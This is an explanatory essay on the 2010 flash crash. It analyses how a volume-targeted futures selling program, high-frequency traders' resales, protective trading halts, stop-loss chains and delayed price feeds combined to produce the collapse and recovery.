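# The 2010 Flash Crash as a system accident among automated trading strategies

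## What happened on 6 May 2010 and how the markets worked

In the flash crash on the afternoon of Thursday, 6 May 2010, US share and index-futures prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The main indices lost more than 5 percent in about five minutes, reached lows about 9 percent below the previous day's close, and then regained most of the sudden loss almost as fast. No news in those minutes could account for the fall. The prices of a few hundred individual shares and funds moved much more strangely, with some trading at a cent and at least one at $100,000.

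The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares, investigated the crash together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out within twelve days, and the final findings followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The most detailed evidence on the futures side comes from non-public exchange records that identify the account behind every trade. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 Journal of Finance study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also used those records. The regulators drew on an early version of that study for their final report, so the two accounts are not independent.

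### The contract, the order book and the traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. An index future is based on the value of a share index, and the two sides settle any difference from the agreed price in cash instead of delivering shares. The contract at the centre of 6 May was the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 when the index stands at 1,100, and the price moves in steps of a quarter of a point. A pension fund that owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis while keeping the shares. If the index then drops, the fund gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the shares.

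On the eve of the crash, outstanding E-mini contracts had a face value of about $152 billion, around 1 percent of the value of all US shares. Prices in the wider market nevertheless tend to follow E-mini prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the economist Joel Hasbrouck, who found that the E-mini contributes more than any other US share-index product to setting the market's price.

The exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. Traders fill the book with limit orders, each of which sets the worst price the trader will accept. Better-priced orders trade first, and among orders at the same price the earliest goes first. A market order has no price limit. It trades immediately against the best-priced orders in the book, then the next best, until it is filled. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level the investor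 has chosen. Investors use stop-loss orders to cap their losses, but in a falling market one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

Suppose the order book holds buy orders for 300 contracts at 1,113.00, 400 at 1,112.75 and 500 at 1,112.50. A market order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up the two better prices and part of the third, so the price falls half a point. If every buy order were a hundredth of that size, the same sale would use up all three prices after 12 contracts, leaving 988 to sell to whoever is bidding lower.

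Liquidity is the capacity of a market to absorb a trade without a large move in price. Regulators gauge it partly by depth, the quantity of orders waiting in the book, and partly by the spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller will take. In the E-mini, the spread is usually a single quarter-point step. A market can trade heavily and still have little liquidity. Between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May, the E-mini traded at about ten times its usual volume for that half-hour, but for part of that time its order book had nearly no buy orders.

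Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers earn a living by standing ready both to buy and to sell. On the share exchanges, a firm could register as a market maker and accept a duty to quote a buying and a selling price at all times. The rules did not limit how far those prices could be from the market price, so a firm that didn't want to trade could post a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent. The E-mini had no registered market makers. Anyone who supplied liquidity there did so by choice and could stop at any moment.

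Many of those who did so in 2010 were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade fast and often and hold only small positions for short times. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by how they traded and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Over the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume. During the crash, the exchange's computer took about three milliseconds on average to process an order, too little time for a person to follow what the programs were doing.

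Arbitrage links the price of the E-mini to the prices of the shares in the S&P 500. Arbitrageurs can trade those shares directly or through SPY, the best-known exchange-traded fund (a fund that holds a basket of assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange). When the E-mini drops below the value implied by the S&P 500 shares, an arbitrageur's program buys the E-mini, sells SPY or the shares, and profits as the gap closes. On ordinary days this keeps prices in line. It also carries selling pressure from Chicago to the share markets, because each purchase of futures comes with a matching sale of shares.

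### The fall and the five-second pause

Traders had been worrying about Greece since the morning. The yearly cost of insuring Greek government debt against default rose to about 9.4 percent of the sum insured, from 8.4 percent the day before, as the European Central Bank held a press conference without addressing whether it might buy Greek bonds. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. (all times are Eastern) the euro began to drop sharply. By 2:30 the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, was 22.5 percent above its opening level. CFTC and SEC staff judged the day up to that point "significant, but not extraordinary".

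At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. A program placed the orders automatically, at a pace that followed recent trading volume and took no account of price. No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day since the start of the year. For several minutes there were enough buyers: high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, arbitrageurs, and investors who wanted to hold the contract. (Chicago clocks run an hour behind New York's, which is why the exchange's own log places the later pause at 1:45. Kirilenko and colleagues attach a Central-time label to 2:32 by mistake.)

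The slide became a plunge at about 2:41. The E-mini lost some 3 percent in four minutes and then nearly 2 percent more in the next half-minute. CFTC and SEC staff recorded these levels over the day:

| Time (Eastern) | E-mini | Dow Jones Industrial Average |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's close | 1,164 | 10,868 |
| 2:00 p.m. | 1,143 | 10,712 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 1,113 | |
| Low, between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. | 1,056 | 9,873 |
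| 2:50 p.m. | 1,096 | 10,232 |
| 2:53 p.m. | 1,118 | |
| Close | 1,122.5 | 10,520 |

Few buy orders were left just before the price reached its low. At 2:45:27 several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts, worth about $58 million, and the price fell 12.75 points, or 51 price steps, in half a second. About two million contracts changed hands on an average day in April. The spread widened from one step to 26. The regulators' staff counted fewer than 1,050 contracts of waiting buy orders at 2:45:28, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day, according to a passage of the final report quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues. The mutual fund's program had by then sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of its order.

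At 2:45:28 the exchange's Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic is a kind of circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. It acts when the latest trade would set off a run of stop-loss orders that could move the price more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. The pause would have lasted another five seconds if too few orders had come in to reopen within six points of the last trade, but enough did. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75, and the price rose from there.

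The pause may have ended the crash. The timing fits, but there is no way to know what would have happened without it. Heavy selling continued as the price recovered, so a halt in selling does not explain the turn. Between 2:46 and 3:00, the ten largest net sellers sold about 67,500 contracts more than they bought, not far below the 72,200 of the previous quarter-hour, and the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The change was in the order book, where buy and sell orders came back into rough balance after the pause and the spread was down to about one step again by 2:50:40. The exchange was already familiar with Stop Logic, which had also tripped in the E-mini 13 times since 2007.

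### Disorder in single shares and funds

Most shares followed the index down and up. About 86 percent of US-listed securities stayed less than 10 percent from their 2:40 price on the way to the day's low. The remaining 14 percent fell further, and some traded at prices unrelated to their value. Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares had stood above $41 at 2:00, traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's, which had cost about $32 an hour earlier, sold for $100,000 each at 2:57:08. VTI, a fund invested across nearly the entire US share market, had traded near $57 at 2:00 but sold for 15 cents at 2:55:32, ten minutes after that market had started to recover.

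Stop-loss orders help to explain the prices near zero. Falling prices triggered these orders, many of which belonged to private investors, and turned each into an order to sell at whatever price was available. Where market makers had withdrawn, the remaining bids were stub quotes. More than 7,400 trades took place at five cents or less.

The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those of 2:40. CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 of them in 326 securities, 227 of which were exchange-traded funds, out of 838 such funds then trading. (The final report puts "over 20,000" such trades between 2:40 and 3:00; in the preliminary count, 18,251 fell inside those twenty minutes and the rest just outside.) Only 91 of the cancelled trades took place between 2:40 and 2:45, while the index was plunging. Another 11,446 took place in the next five minutes and 4,703 in the five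 after that, with the E-mini already recovering. The staff's final report accordingly describes "two liquidity crises", one in the E-mini and the other in individual stocks (quoted in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Many private investors lost money in the second crisis, which an explanation covering only the futures leaves out.

The shares in the cancelled trades were worth about $212 million at 2:40 prices, a small sum next to the roughly $57 billion of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00. Roughly 87,000 other trades went through at 10 to 60 percent below the 2:40 price. They did not meet the 60 percent threshold for cancellation, so those losses stood. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to sensible prices. The coordinated circuit breakers that can halt shares and futures together never tripped. The next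 morning all clearing members, the firms that guarantee payment for trades, paid what they owed on time.

### The question the day left

In their first inquiry, CFTC and SEC staff saw no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, and CFTC staff found no significant malfunction in the futures market. Stop Logic worked as designed. There were other possible causes. The mutual fund had set its program to sell at any price, and some firms received price data late. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. He had been active in the E-mini on the day of the crash.

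The day after the final report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in a statement titled *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to the worsening news from Europe, the disappearing liquidity, the large sale and the arbitrage that spread the trouble from one market to the next. His list leaves open how much each factor mattered. It also leaves open whether some part of the market failed, someone did wrong, or sound parts combined badly in what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system accident.

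## How the selling program and fast traders fed each other

Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund manager in Kansas, sold the 75,000 contracts. Its program's only instruction about pace was to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Kirilenko and colleagues quote this from the regulators' final report.

Such a rule is meant to keep the program's sales a small part of the market. If 10,000 contracts traded in the last minute, the program's target for the next minute is 900, and it sells more slowly when trading slows. This works as long as volume roughly reflects how many contracts buyers are willing to keep. On 6 May it no longer did, because much of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts to one another.

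### The loop step by step

High-frequency traders were among the first to buy from the selling program. They bought about 3,000 contracts in roughly the first ten minutes, while the price was falling, according to the May 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

From 3 to 6 May, the high-frequency traders' combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers' never passed 1,500. Together, the two groups stayed below 6,000 contracts throughout, less than a twelfth of what the program had to sell.

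High-frequency traders therefore soon had to resell what they bought. Some of their contracts went to investors or arbitrageurs who could keep them, but many went to other high-frequency traders with the same small limits, who resold them in turn. The 2014 version calls this a "hot potato" effect. It was strongest just before the exchange's five-second pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, while their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts.

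Every resale counted as volume. A minute later the program applied its 9 percent to the larger total and sold faster, which gave the fast traders more contracts to buy and pass on. Albert Kyle, who co-wrote the study, said in his 2014 slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that the burst of hot-potato volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

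The program sold faster as the day's trading grew heavier. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at about 7,000 a minute. But the price rose during the faster stretch, so fast selling by the program was not enough to push the price down when buyers were plentiful.

### A model of the volume loop

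A small model shows how strong such a loop can become. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not an estimate of what happened on 6 May. Let V0 be the volume that would trade each minute without the program, s(t) the program's sales in minute t, and V(t) the total volume in that minute. Let k be the number of times that each contract the program sells changes hands again within the same minute. Then:

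s(t) = 0.09 × V(t−1)

V(t) = V0 + (1 + k) × s(t)

Suppose V0 is 10,000 contracts and k is 5. In the first minute the program sells 900 contracts, and each is traded six times, once in the original sale and five times in resales. Total volume is 10,000 + 5,400 = 15,400. In the second minute the program sells 9 percent of that, or 1,386, and volume reaches 18,316. The increases shrink each minute, and volume levels off near 21,700.

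To find the steady level for any k, set V(t) equal to V(t−1) and solve:

V = V0 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

| Resales per contract (k) | Steady volume | Program's sales per minute if V0 = 10,000 | Minutes to sell 75,000 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 V0 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 2.17 V0 | 1,957 | 38 |
| 8 | 5.26 V0 | 4,737 | 16 |
| above about 10.1 | none | keeps rising | |

Increasing the number of resales, k, from zero to five doubles the volume, and increasing it from five to eight more than doubles the volume again. Once k passes about 10.1, 0.09 × (1 + k) exceeds one. Each minute's volume then leads to a larger volume in the next, so volume never reaches a steady level and grows until the program has sold everything or something outside the loop stops it.

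The true k can't be measured from the trade records, because E-mini contracts are interchangeable and no record links a resale to the original sale. In the 2014 version of the study, trading during the crash was 14 times the size of the program's order. If the program had set off every one of those trades, k would have averaged 13, which is a loose upper limit. Much of the trading would have happened anyway, so the true figure was lower, but it could have been above or below 10.1.

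The model leaves out a great deal, above all price and market depth, so nothing in its two equations makes the price fall. Each trade has a buyer, and a deep enough market could trade five times its usual volume with hardly any change in price. Resales also don't add to the number of contracts that someone must finally keep, which is 75,000 in every row of the table, but they shorten the time in which those final buyers have to appear. This might have cost the fund a little on a day with a full order book, but it mattered much more on 6 May, when hardly any buy orders were left at the low.

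The model also holds k and V0 fixed, but real fast traders resell more or less often as conditions change, and a falling price brings out other sellers. Other investors were selling heavily too. The study's fundamental sellers, defined as accounts that ended the day with a sizeable net sale, sold about 94,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause. The program's 35,000 were a little over a third of that.

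### What the account records show about the fast traders

The evidence on the fast traders comes almost entirely from exchange records that Kirilenko and colleagues obtained through the CFTC. These cover every regular trade in the main E-mini contract over 405 minutes of each day from 3 to 6 May. For each trade, they list the two accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second and the place in the sequence. They also identify which side had an order waiting in the book and which side, called the "aggressive" one, traded against it. The study did not use records of orders that never traded, so it cannot show who cancelled bids as the price fell.

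To count as an intermediary in the study, an account had to pass three tests on the days before the crash:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the three days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of its volume.
- Its position during the day, measured every minute, typically strayed from the closing position by no more than 0.5 percent of its volume.

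The 16 intermediaries with the most trades became the high-frequency traders and the rest became the market makers. Both kept these labels on 6 May whatever they did that day, so the sorting itself could not hide a change in behaviour. The study sorted all other accounts afresh each day. It called an account a fundamental buyer or seller if its net purchase or sale for the day came to at least 15 percent of its volume, a small trader if it traded fewer than 10 contracts, and otherwise an opportunistic trader. That last group includes many arbitrageurs. The 2014 version gives these figures for 6 May:

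| Group | Accounts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.3% |

The main test measures how each group's position changed with the price from one second to the next. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell. In the 2014 estimates, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose one step than in a second when it did not change. Market makers sold as the price rose and bought as it fell, which is how a traditional market maker serves customers who want to trade immediately.

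The study then tested whether these patterns changed while the price was falling on 6 May. The market makers' pattern did change. For high-frequency traders, only one price term changed by a statistically significant amount, and a joint test did not find a change. The published abstract therefore reports that their trading pattern "did not change when prices fell during the Flash Crash".

This result is limited, partly because the fall lasted only 808 seconds, which makes the estimates for it imprecise. By the 2014 figures, the 32-contract response could have shifted by about a dozen contracts in either direction without the test detecting it. Other measures did change. Over the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders did 55 percent of the aggressive selling just before the best bid dropped. On 6 May as a whole, their share was 39 percent, while opportunistic traders' share rose from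 21 to 34 percent. The 2014 version describes "significant changes" in the fast traders' patterns on this evidence, whereas the published version describes their behaviour as qualitatively similar.

### Why unchanged behaviour can still contribute

Fast traders could have made the crash worse even if they followed exactly the same rules as on other days, because a rule that does little harm in a full order book can do a lot in an empty one. The 2014 abstract states that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published abstract drops the word "contributed" and reports only that their trading pattern stayed the same, which is compatible with the earlier statement.

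In an example from Kirilenko and colleagues, buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at the best price of 1,000.00. Fast traders see that these orders are about to run out and sell 100 contracts to the last bidders. They then offer to buy at 999.75, one step lower, and to sell at 1,000.00. If others keep selling, the fast traders buy back at 999.75 and together make $1,250. If the selling stops, they can buy back at about the price they sold at and lose almost nothing.

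On a calm day, this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. Slower market makers lose money because the last bids that the fast traders hit are often theirs. When selling is heavy and bids are scarce, the last 100 contracts at a price run out far more often, so the same rule produces far more selling into a falling market. On 6 May, the best bid stepped down in this way 4,377 times, compared with 4,062 times in the previous three days combined.

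The fast traders' position limits worked in a similar way. These traders bought early in the price decline, which slowed it a little. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price dropped sharply at the same time. These sales were small compared with the program's 35,000 contracts, but they came when the order book was almost empty. Market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

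Kyle concludes in his slides that the fast traders' positions were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. His argument is convincing about the positions, because even if all 16 accounts had kept every contract they bought, the market would still have needed buyers for tens of thousands more. But it doesn't cover their trading volume, which was enormous compared with their positions and determined how fast the program sold. Kyle treats that volume as a separate way in which they made the crash worse, and it is probably the more important one.

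According to the study's figures, fundamental sellers sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought up to the pause. Of these, fundamental buyers took about 49,700. Opportunistic traders bought most of the remaining 34,000, many of them probably as arbitrage against shares or SPY.

### Disputes over the fund's order

Critics of the regulators' account have argued that the program was too small, too passive or too late to have caused the fall. Nanex, a market-data company, disputed the central claim that one big trade set off the collapse, according to aiCIO, a publication for institutional investors. Nanex argued that the program placed its offers in the book and waited for buyers, and never sent an order that could trade at once. If so, it would be hard to blame the program for using up the bids.

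Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who had access to the seller's own trades, report in a 2016 draft of their paper that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this draft against Nanex. If the draft is right, at least half of the orders took waiting bids. Some of the limit orders may have done so too, because a limit order to sell trades at once if its price is at or below the best bid. Fundamental sellers as a group used limit orders for about 90 percent of their volume on 6 May, yet about 66 percent of their volume was aggressive. Nanex's claim looks wrong, though the exact share of the program's sales that took waiting bids remains unclear.

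The same data weaken the opposite view, that the program drove the price down by itself. Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), a post by a brokerage firm, quotes the conclusion of an early draft by Menkveld that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep drops before the pause. Strong net selling by others followed those trades by about 300 milliseconds, and the price fell sharply at that moment. Menkveld's draft suggests that the crash "really is the product of agent interaction".

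A delay of 300 milliseconds is far too short for people to react, so other programs may have been responding to the fund's. However, the draft also found that the seller timed trades to benefit from brief price rises rather than blindly following the volume target. Such rises tend to reverse, so some falls right after the program's sales would have happened anyway. These findings call for some caution because the fund supplied the data and had an interest in the result, although the draft declared no competing interests.

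The day after the final report, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended its market and its customer. It called the sale a genuine hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio, entered in small orders whose total size other traders did not know. It also said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of volume while the program ran. By CME's figures, the program made less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and more than half of its order traded as the price was recovering.

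Both figures for the program's share of trading while it ran are consistent with the feedback loop. A program that follows a 9 percent rule has a share of about 9 percent however many resales it sets off, as in every row of the model. Its share drops below that when volume is growing quickly, because it bases its sales on the previous minute's smaller total. If volume grows by 80 percent in a minute, 9 percent of the old total is only 5 percent of the new one. The low share before the bottom may mean that the program was lagging behind rapidly growing volume, or that it was selling less than its rule called for. In either case, other traders made more than 95 percent of the sales in those minutes, and many of those sales were resales.

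The 1.3 percent figure compares the order with daily volume, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands. That makes it a poor measure of how many contracts the market can take from a seller who doesn't buy them back. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 sale with four earlier cases, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987. They measure sales against each market's own speed of trading, not against clock time. By that measure, sales that had seemed too small to matter were outliers that could have caused large crashes.

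Like the exchange, Waddell & Reed argued in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily" and that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. The claim about size is doubtful, since no other trader had changed its position by so much in a day that year. The claim about the rally is true only of the later part of the sale, since the price fell about 5 percent while the program was selling before the pause.

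Still, the rally is the strongest objection. It means that the program alone could not have set the price, so any explanation must include the state of the buy side. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, the economists Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin gave the fund more weight. They found that an unsettled market, together with the size and execution of the fund's trades, was enough to explain the crash.

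The account records partly support this. Before the pause, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, which is almost the same as the program's sales up to then. Subtracting those sales leaves the two sides nearly equal, but they might not have been equal without the program, because some of the buyers bought only because the price had fallen.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a reason for the missing buyers. Arbitrage normally lets a seller of E-minis also draw on buyers of SPY and the underlying shares. If arbitrage stops, the seller has only the E-mini buyers in Chicago. They call their evidence that such a breakdown came before the crash "suggestive". Their account fits with a program that could sell at little cost in a healthy market but had to accept very low prices when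 the markets were disconnected.

Most of the fund's contracts traded in the minutes after the breakdown. At the widest point, E-mini sellers were asking over 1 percent less than SPY buyers were offering, a gap that working arbitrage would have closed. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates the extra cost to the seller at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or about 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the order's value. That is a high cost for a hedge, and he counts the seller as a victim of the crash.

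### Whether each program made sense for its owner

Fast traders hold small positions because they earn a tiny amount per trade and can lose much more if the price moves while they are holding contracts. They protected themselves by selling out when their positions neared their limits and by getting ahead of slower traders when bids were about to run out. Because the order book does not show who is buying or selling, a fast trader could not tell whether the next buyer was a pension fund that would keep the contract or another fast trader about to resell it. It also could not know that the fund running the selling program had tens of thousands of contracts left to sell.

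The fund's case is more mixed. Hedging was ordinary on a day of bad news from Europe, and Waddell & Reed described its futures trades as part of "the normal operation of our flexible portfolio funds" in a statement that Fortune (2010) printed. Tying sales to trading volume is also a sensible way to avoid dominating a market.

There is also a reason to ignore the price. A program that stops selling below some price leaves the fund exposed during the kind of decline it was meant to hedge against, and the program may never finish if the market keeps falling. If the order is small enough for the market to absorb, a manager could reasonably accept an uncertain price to make sure the hedge is completed.

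The order was large, and the program had nothing else to slow it down. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the program ran with no human participation, and according to Kyle's slides, the sale was quick compared with others of similar size. A cap on contracts per minute would have let the fund hedge while breaking the link between resales and the program's speed. If the fund had accepted finishing at 3:47, it could have started at 2:32, sold 1,000 contracts a minute, and still finished within the trading day. A rule to pause for a few minutes after a very sharp fall would also have helped, at the risk of a worse price later.

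Following volume and ignoring price was a defensible choice, but combining it with so large an order and no limit on speed was careless on a day when liquidity was already thinning. The fund could have recognized this without foreseeing a market-wide crash, because a seller who sells too fast is the first to lose money. The fast traders' owners had no such reason to fault their own rules. The losses those rules caused fell mostly on slower traders and on the fund, whose program treated the volume from the fast traders' resales as a sign that the market could absorb more selling.

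## How protective shutdowns deepened the fall

Heavy selling makes a price fall sharply only when few buyers are waiting. On 6 May, many firms that usually supplied bids stopped trading, often because their own safety systems had shut down their programs. These shutdowns protected the individual firms but together left the remaining sellers with almost no buyers.

### Pauses triggered by price moves and losses

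In an integrity pause, a trading firm's own system automatically stops trading when its data or losses look wrong. It might do this when prices have moved too far in the last few minutes, the firm has lost too much that day, or incoming prices are implausible. The system then withdraws its waiting orders and sends no new ones until someone has found out what happened.

People also halted trading manually. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 2011, describes staff with what amounted to a large red stop button on their screens. Some traders told the regulators' investigators that they had feared they had missed news of a catastrophe. Others suspected a technical fault, such as corrupted price data. Firms cancelled huge numbers of orders without replacing them, and the market in some shares practically ceased to exist.

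A high-speed market maker has good reason to stop trading early. The finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that such firms typically earn a small fraction of a penny per share. If a firm earns a tenth of a cent per share and bad data leads it to pay 50 cents too much for one share, it loses what it would normally earn on 500. Angel called it "the rational thing" to stop trading until the firm knows what is wrong.

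A firm that stops trading gives up only the small profits it would have made in the meantime. Anyone who still needs to sell gets a worse price, because with fewer bids in the order book the same sale pushes the price down further. That larger move may then exceed another firm's limit, so that firm stops too. Firms with tight limits leave first and make firms with looser limits more likely to follow. A program can cancel its orders in milliseconds, but the people who have to check the data and restart it may need minutes.

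Protective shutdowns explain the fall in individual shares better than the fall in the E-mini, where high-frequency traders were still trading heavily just before the exchange's five-second pause. Most of the share trades that the exchanges later cancelled took place in the ten minutes after the index plunged, and few during the plunge itself, as one would expect if the fall in the index led many firms to pause trading and those pauses then emptied the order books for individual shares.

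Another safety limit may have weakened the link between futures and shares. Clearing firms, which guarantee traders' payments, cap each trader's positions. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis and sells SPY takes little risk overall but holds a large position at each exchange. Prices usually go up and down enough for the arbitrageur to reverse these trades soon, but on 6 May they kept falling for several minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) conjecture in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that many arbitrageurs reached their limits and had to stop.

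That would explain why the price gap between SPY and the E-mini stayed wide for about three minutes, starting shortly after 2:46:30. The three researchers had no records of individual traders' limits, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

### The data check that misfired

Fast trading firms bought direct price feeds from each exchange and traded on those. They also received a public feed that combines data from all the exchanges. Combining the data takes time, so the public feed was too slow to trade on, but firms used it to check the direct feeds. Many systems stopped trading when the two disagreed, because the firm's programs might be about to send orders based on wrong prices.

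This check assumes that the public feed is only slightly late. On 6 May, prices on the New York Stock Exchange's own feeds were about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for several shares the exchange's data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late on average. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) cites these figures from the regulators' final report.

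A $40 share falling as fast as the E-mini did just before the five-second pause would lose about 50 cents in 20 seconds. A firm comparing its two feeds would therefore see the share at, say, $39.50 on the direct feed and $40.00 on the one running 20 seconds late. The direct feed was right, but the firm could not tell that from the comparison, because a corrupted direct feed would have looked the same. So a firm with good data might stop trading because of a delay in data it didn't trade on.

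According to the blog post *So that's what caused that "flash crash"*, Nanex reported that New York quotes received their time stamps only after leaving a queue. If so, the time stamps would have made delayed quotes look current.

The post gives a different reason for blaming the delay. It treats the market's trading programs as one very large control system, and delayed feedback can destabilise almost any control system. On that view, the programs that kept trading on old prices did the damage, not those that stopped. This could have happened to traders who relied on the public feed, but it is less likely to explain the fastest firms' behaviour, because they traded on direct feeds.

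### A stop-loss chain in numbers

Integrity pauses thin the order book by taking buy orders out of the market. Stop-loss orders do the most harm in a thin book, because they add sell orders when there are few buy orders to match them.

Suppose buyers have bid for 100 E-mini contracts at 1,060.00 and another 100 at every quarter-point below. Three investors have placed stop-loss orders: one for 200 contracts at 1,059.75, one for 250 at 1,059.25 and one for 300 at 1,058.75. Then somebody sells 150 contracts, and no new bids arrive in time.

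| Sale | Contracts | First price | Last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sale | 150 | 1,060.00 | 1,059.75 |
| Stop-loss at 1,059.75 | 200 | 1,059.75 | 1,059.25 |
| Stop-loss at 1,059.25 | 250 | 1,059.25 | 1,058.75 |
| Stop-loss at 1,058.75 | 300 | 1,058.50 | 1,058.00 |

The original sale of 150 contracts uses up the bids at 1,060.00 and half of those at 1,059.75. That price triggers the first stop-loss order, which pushes the price down to the trigger of the second, and so on. In total, 900 contracts are sold and the price falls two points. Without the stop-loss orders, it would have fallen a quarter of a point.

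If the order book instead holds 1,000 contracts at each price, all 150 contracts trade at 1,060.00 and trigger no stop-loss orders. The investors have taken the same precautions in both cases. The difference is the number of waiting bids, which integrity pauses reduce.

Investors can't see a chain of stop-loss orders coming because, as Min and Borch point out, the orders stay hidden until the price reaches their trigger. Once the first order is triggered, no one has time to step in.

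Unlike investors, the exchange had a computer that could calculate how far the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price. In the example, they move it by 1.75 points, well short of Stop Logic's six-point limit. The halt at 2:45:28 therefore indicates that a much longer chain of these orders was about to start in the E-mini.

### The dispute over late data

CFTC and SEC staff agreed that integrity pauses contributed to the loss of liquidity. In passages quoted by Min and Borch, the staff wrote that rapid price drops led firms "to curtail, pause, and sometimes completely halt, their trading activities". They also accepted that late data triggered some pauses, but denied that these played "a dominant role". The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many firms stopped because of late data and how many because of falling prices.

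Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin present evidence about a different delay from the one at the New York Stock Exchange. About 18 percent of SPY trading on 6 May took place away from the exchanges, for example in private trading venues or within brokers that matched their own customers' orders. The rules at the time gave firms 90 seconds to report these trades to the public feed.

At 2:42:45 some of the reports began to lag visibly behind the market. Others were still on time, so the reported price of SPY jumped back and forth between the current price and an older one. The delay grew to 90 seconds by 2:46:18, and from then on the late trades were labeled as out of sequence. For the three and a half minutes before that, anyone watching the public feed could have mistaken old prices for current ones.

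Such jumps were extremely rare on other days. The researchers counted the quarter-seconds in which the highest and lowest reported prices of SPY were more than 50 cents apart. They found 878 on 6 May, all after 2:42:45. Of the 33 other days they examined, 27 had none and six had one each.

The late reports may have been only a symptom of the crash. Trading was so fast that some firms could have fallen behind with their reporting without this affecting anyone's decision to trade. The delays could also have been a cause, if programs withdrew because they could no longer determine the right price and returned when the confusion ended. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who called their observations "preliminary and tenuous", could not decide between these explanations and allowed that both might be partly true. To decide, they would have needed to know which data feeds the programs used and what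 made them withdraw, and trading firms keep that information private.

The E-mini was already plunging when the late reports became visible, so the reports probably didn't start the fall, though they could have made it worse.

The paper's introduction dates the recovery to when the late trades began to carry a label. Its more detailed account places the turn in prices about half a minute earlier, at roughly 2:45:48, when the late reports stopped for about five seconds, so the labels can't have started the recovery. The gap in the reports might have helped, but it could equally have been a side effect of the exchange's pause a few seconds earlier.

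Min and Borch cite a 2017 version of this research as evidence that data problems were a critical part of the crash. The 2016 draft does not support such a strong claim. It also does not show that the late New York data caused firms to stop trading, because it covers off-exchange trades in a single fund.

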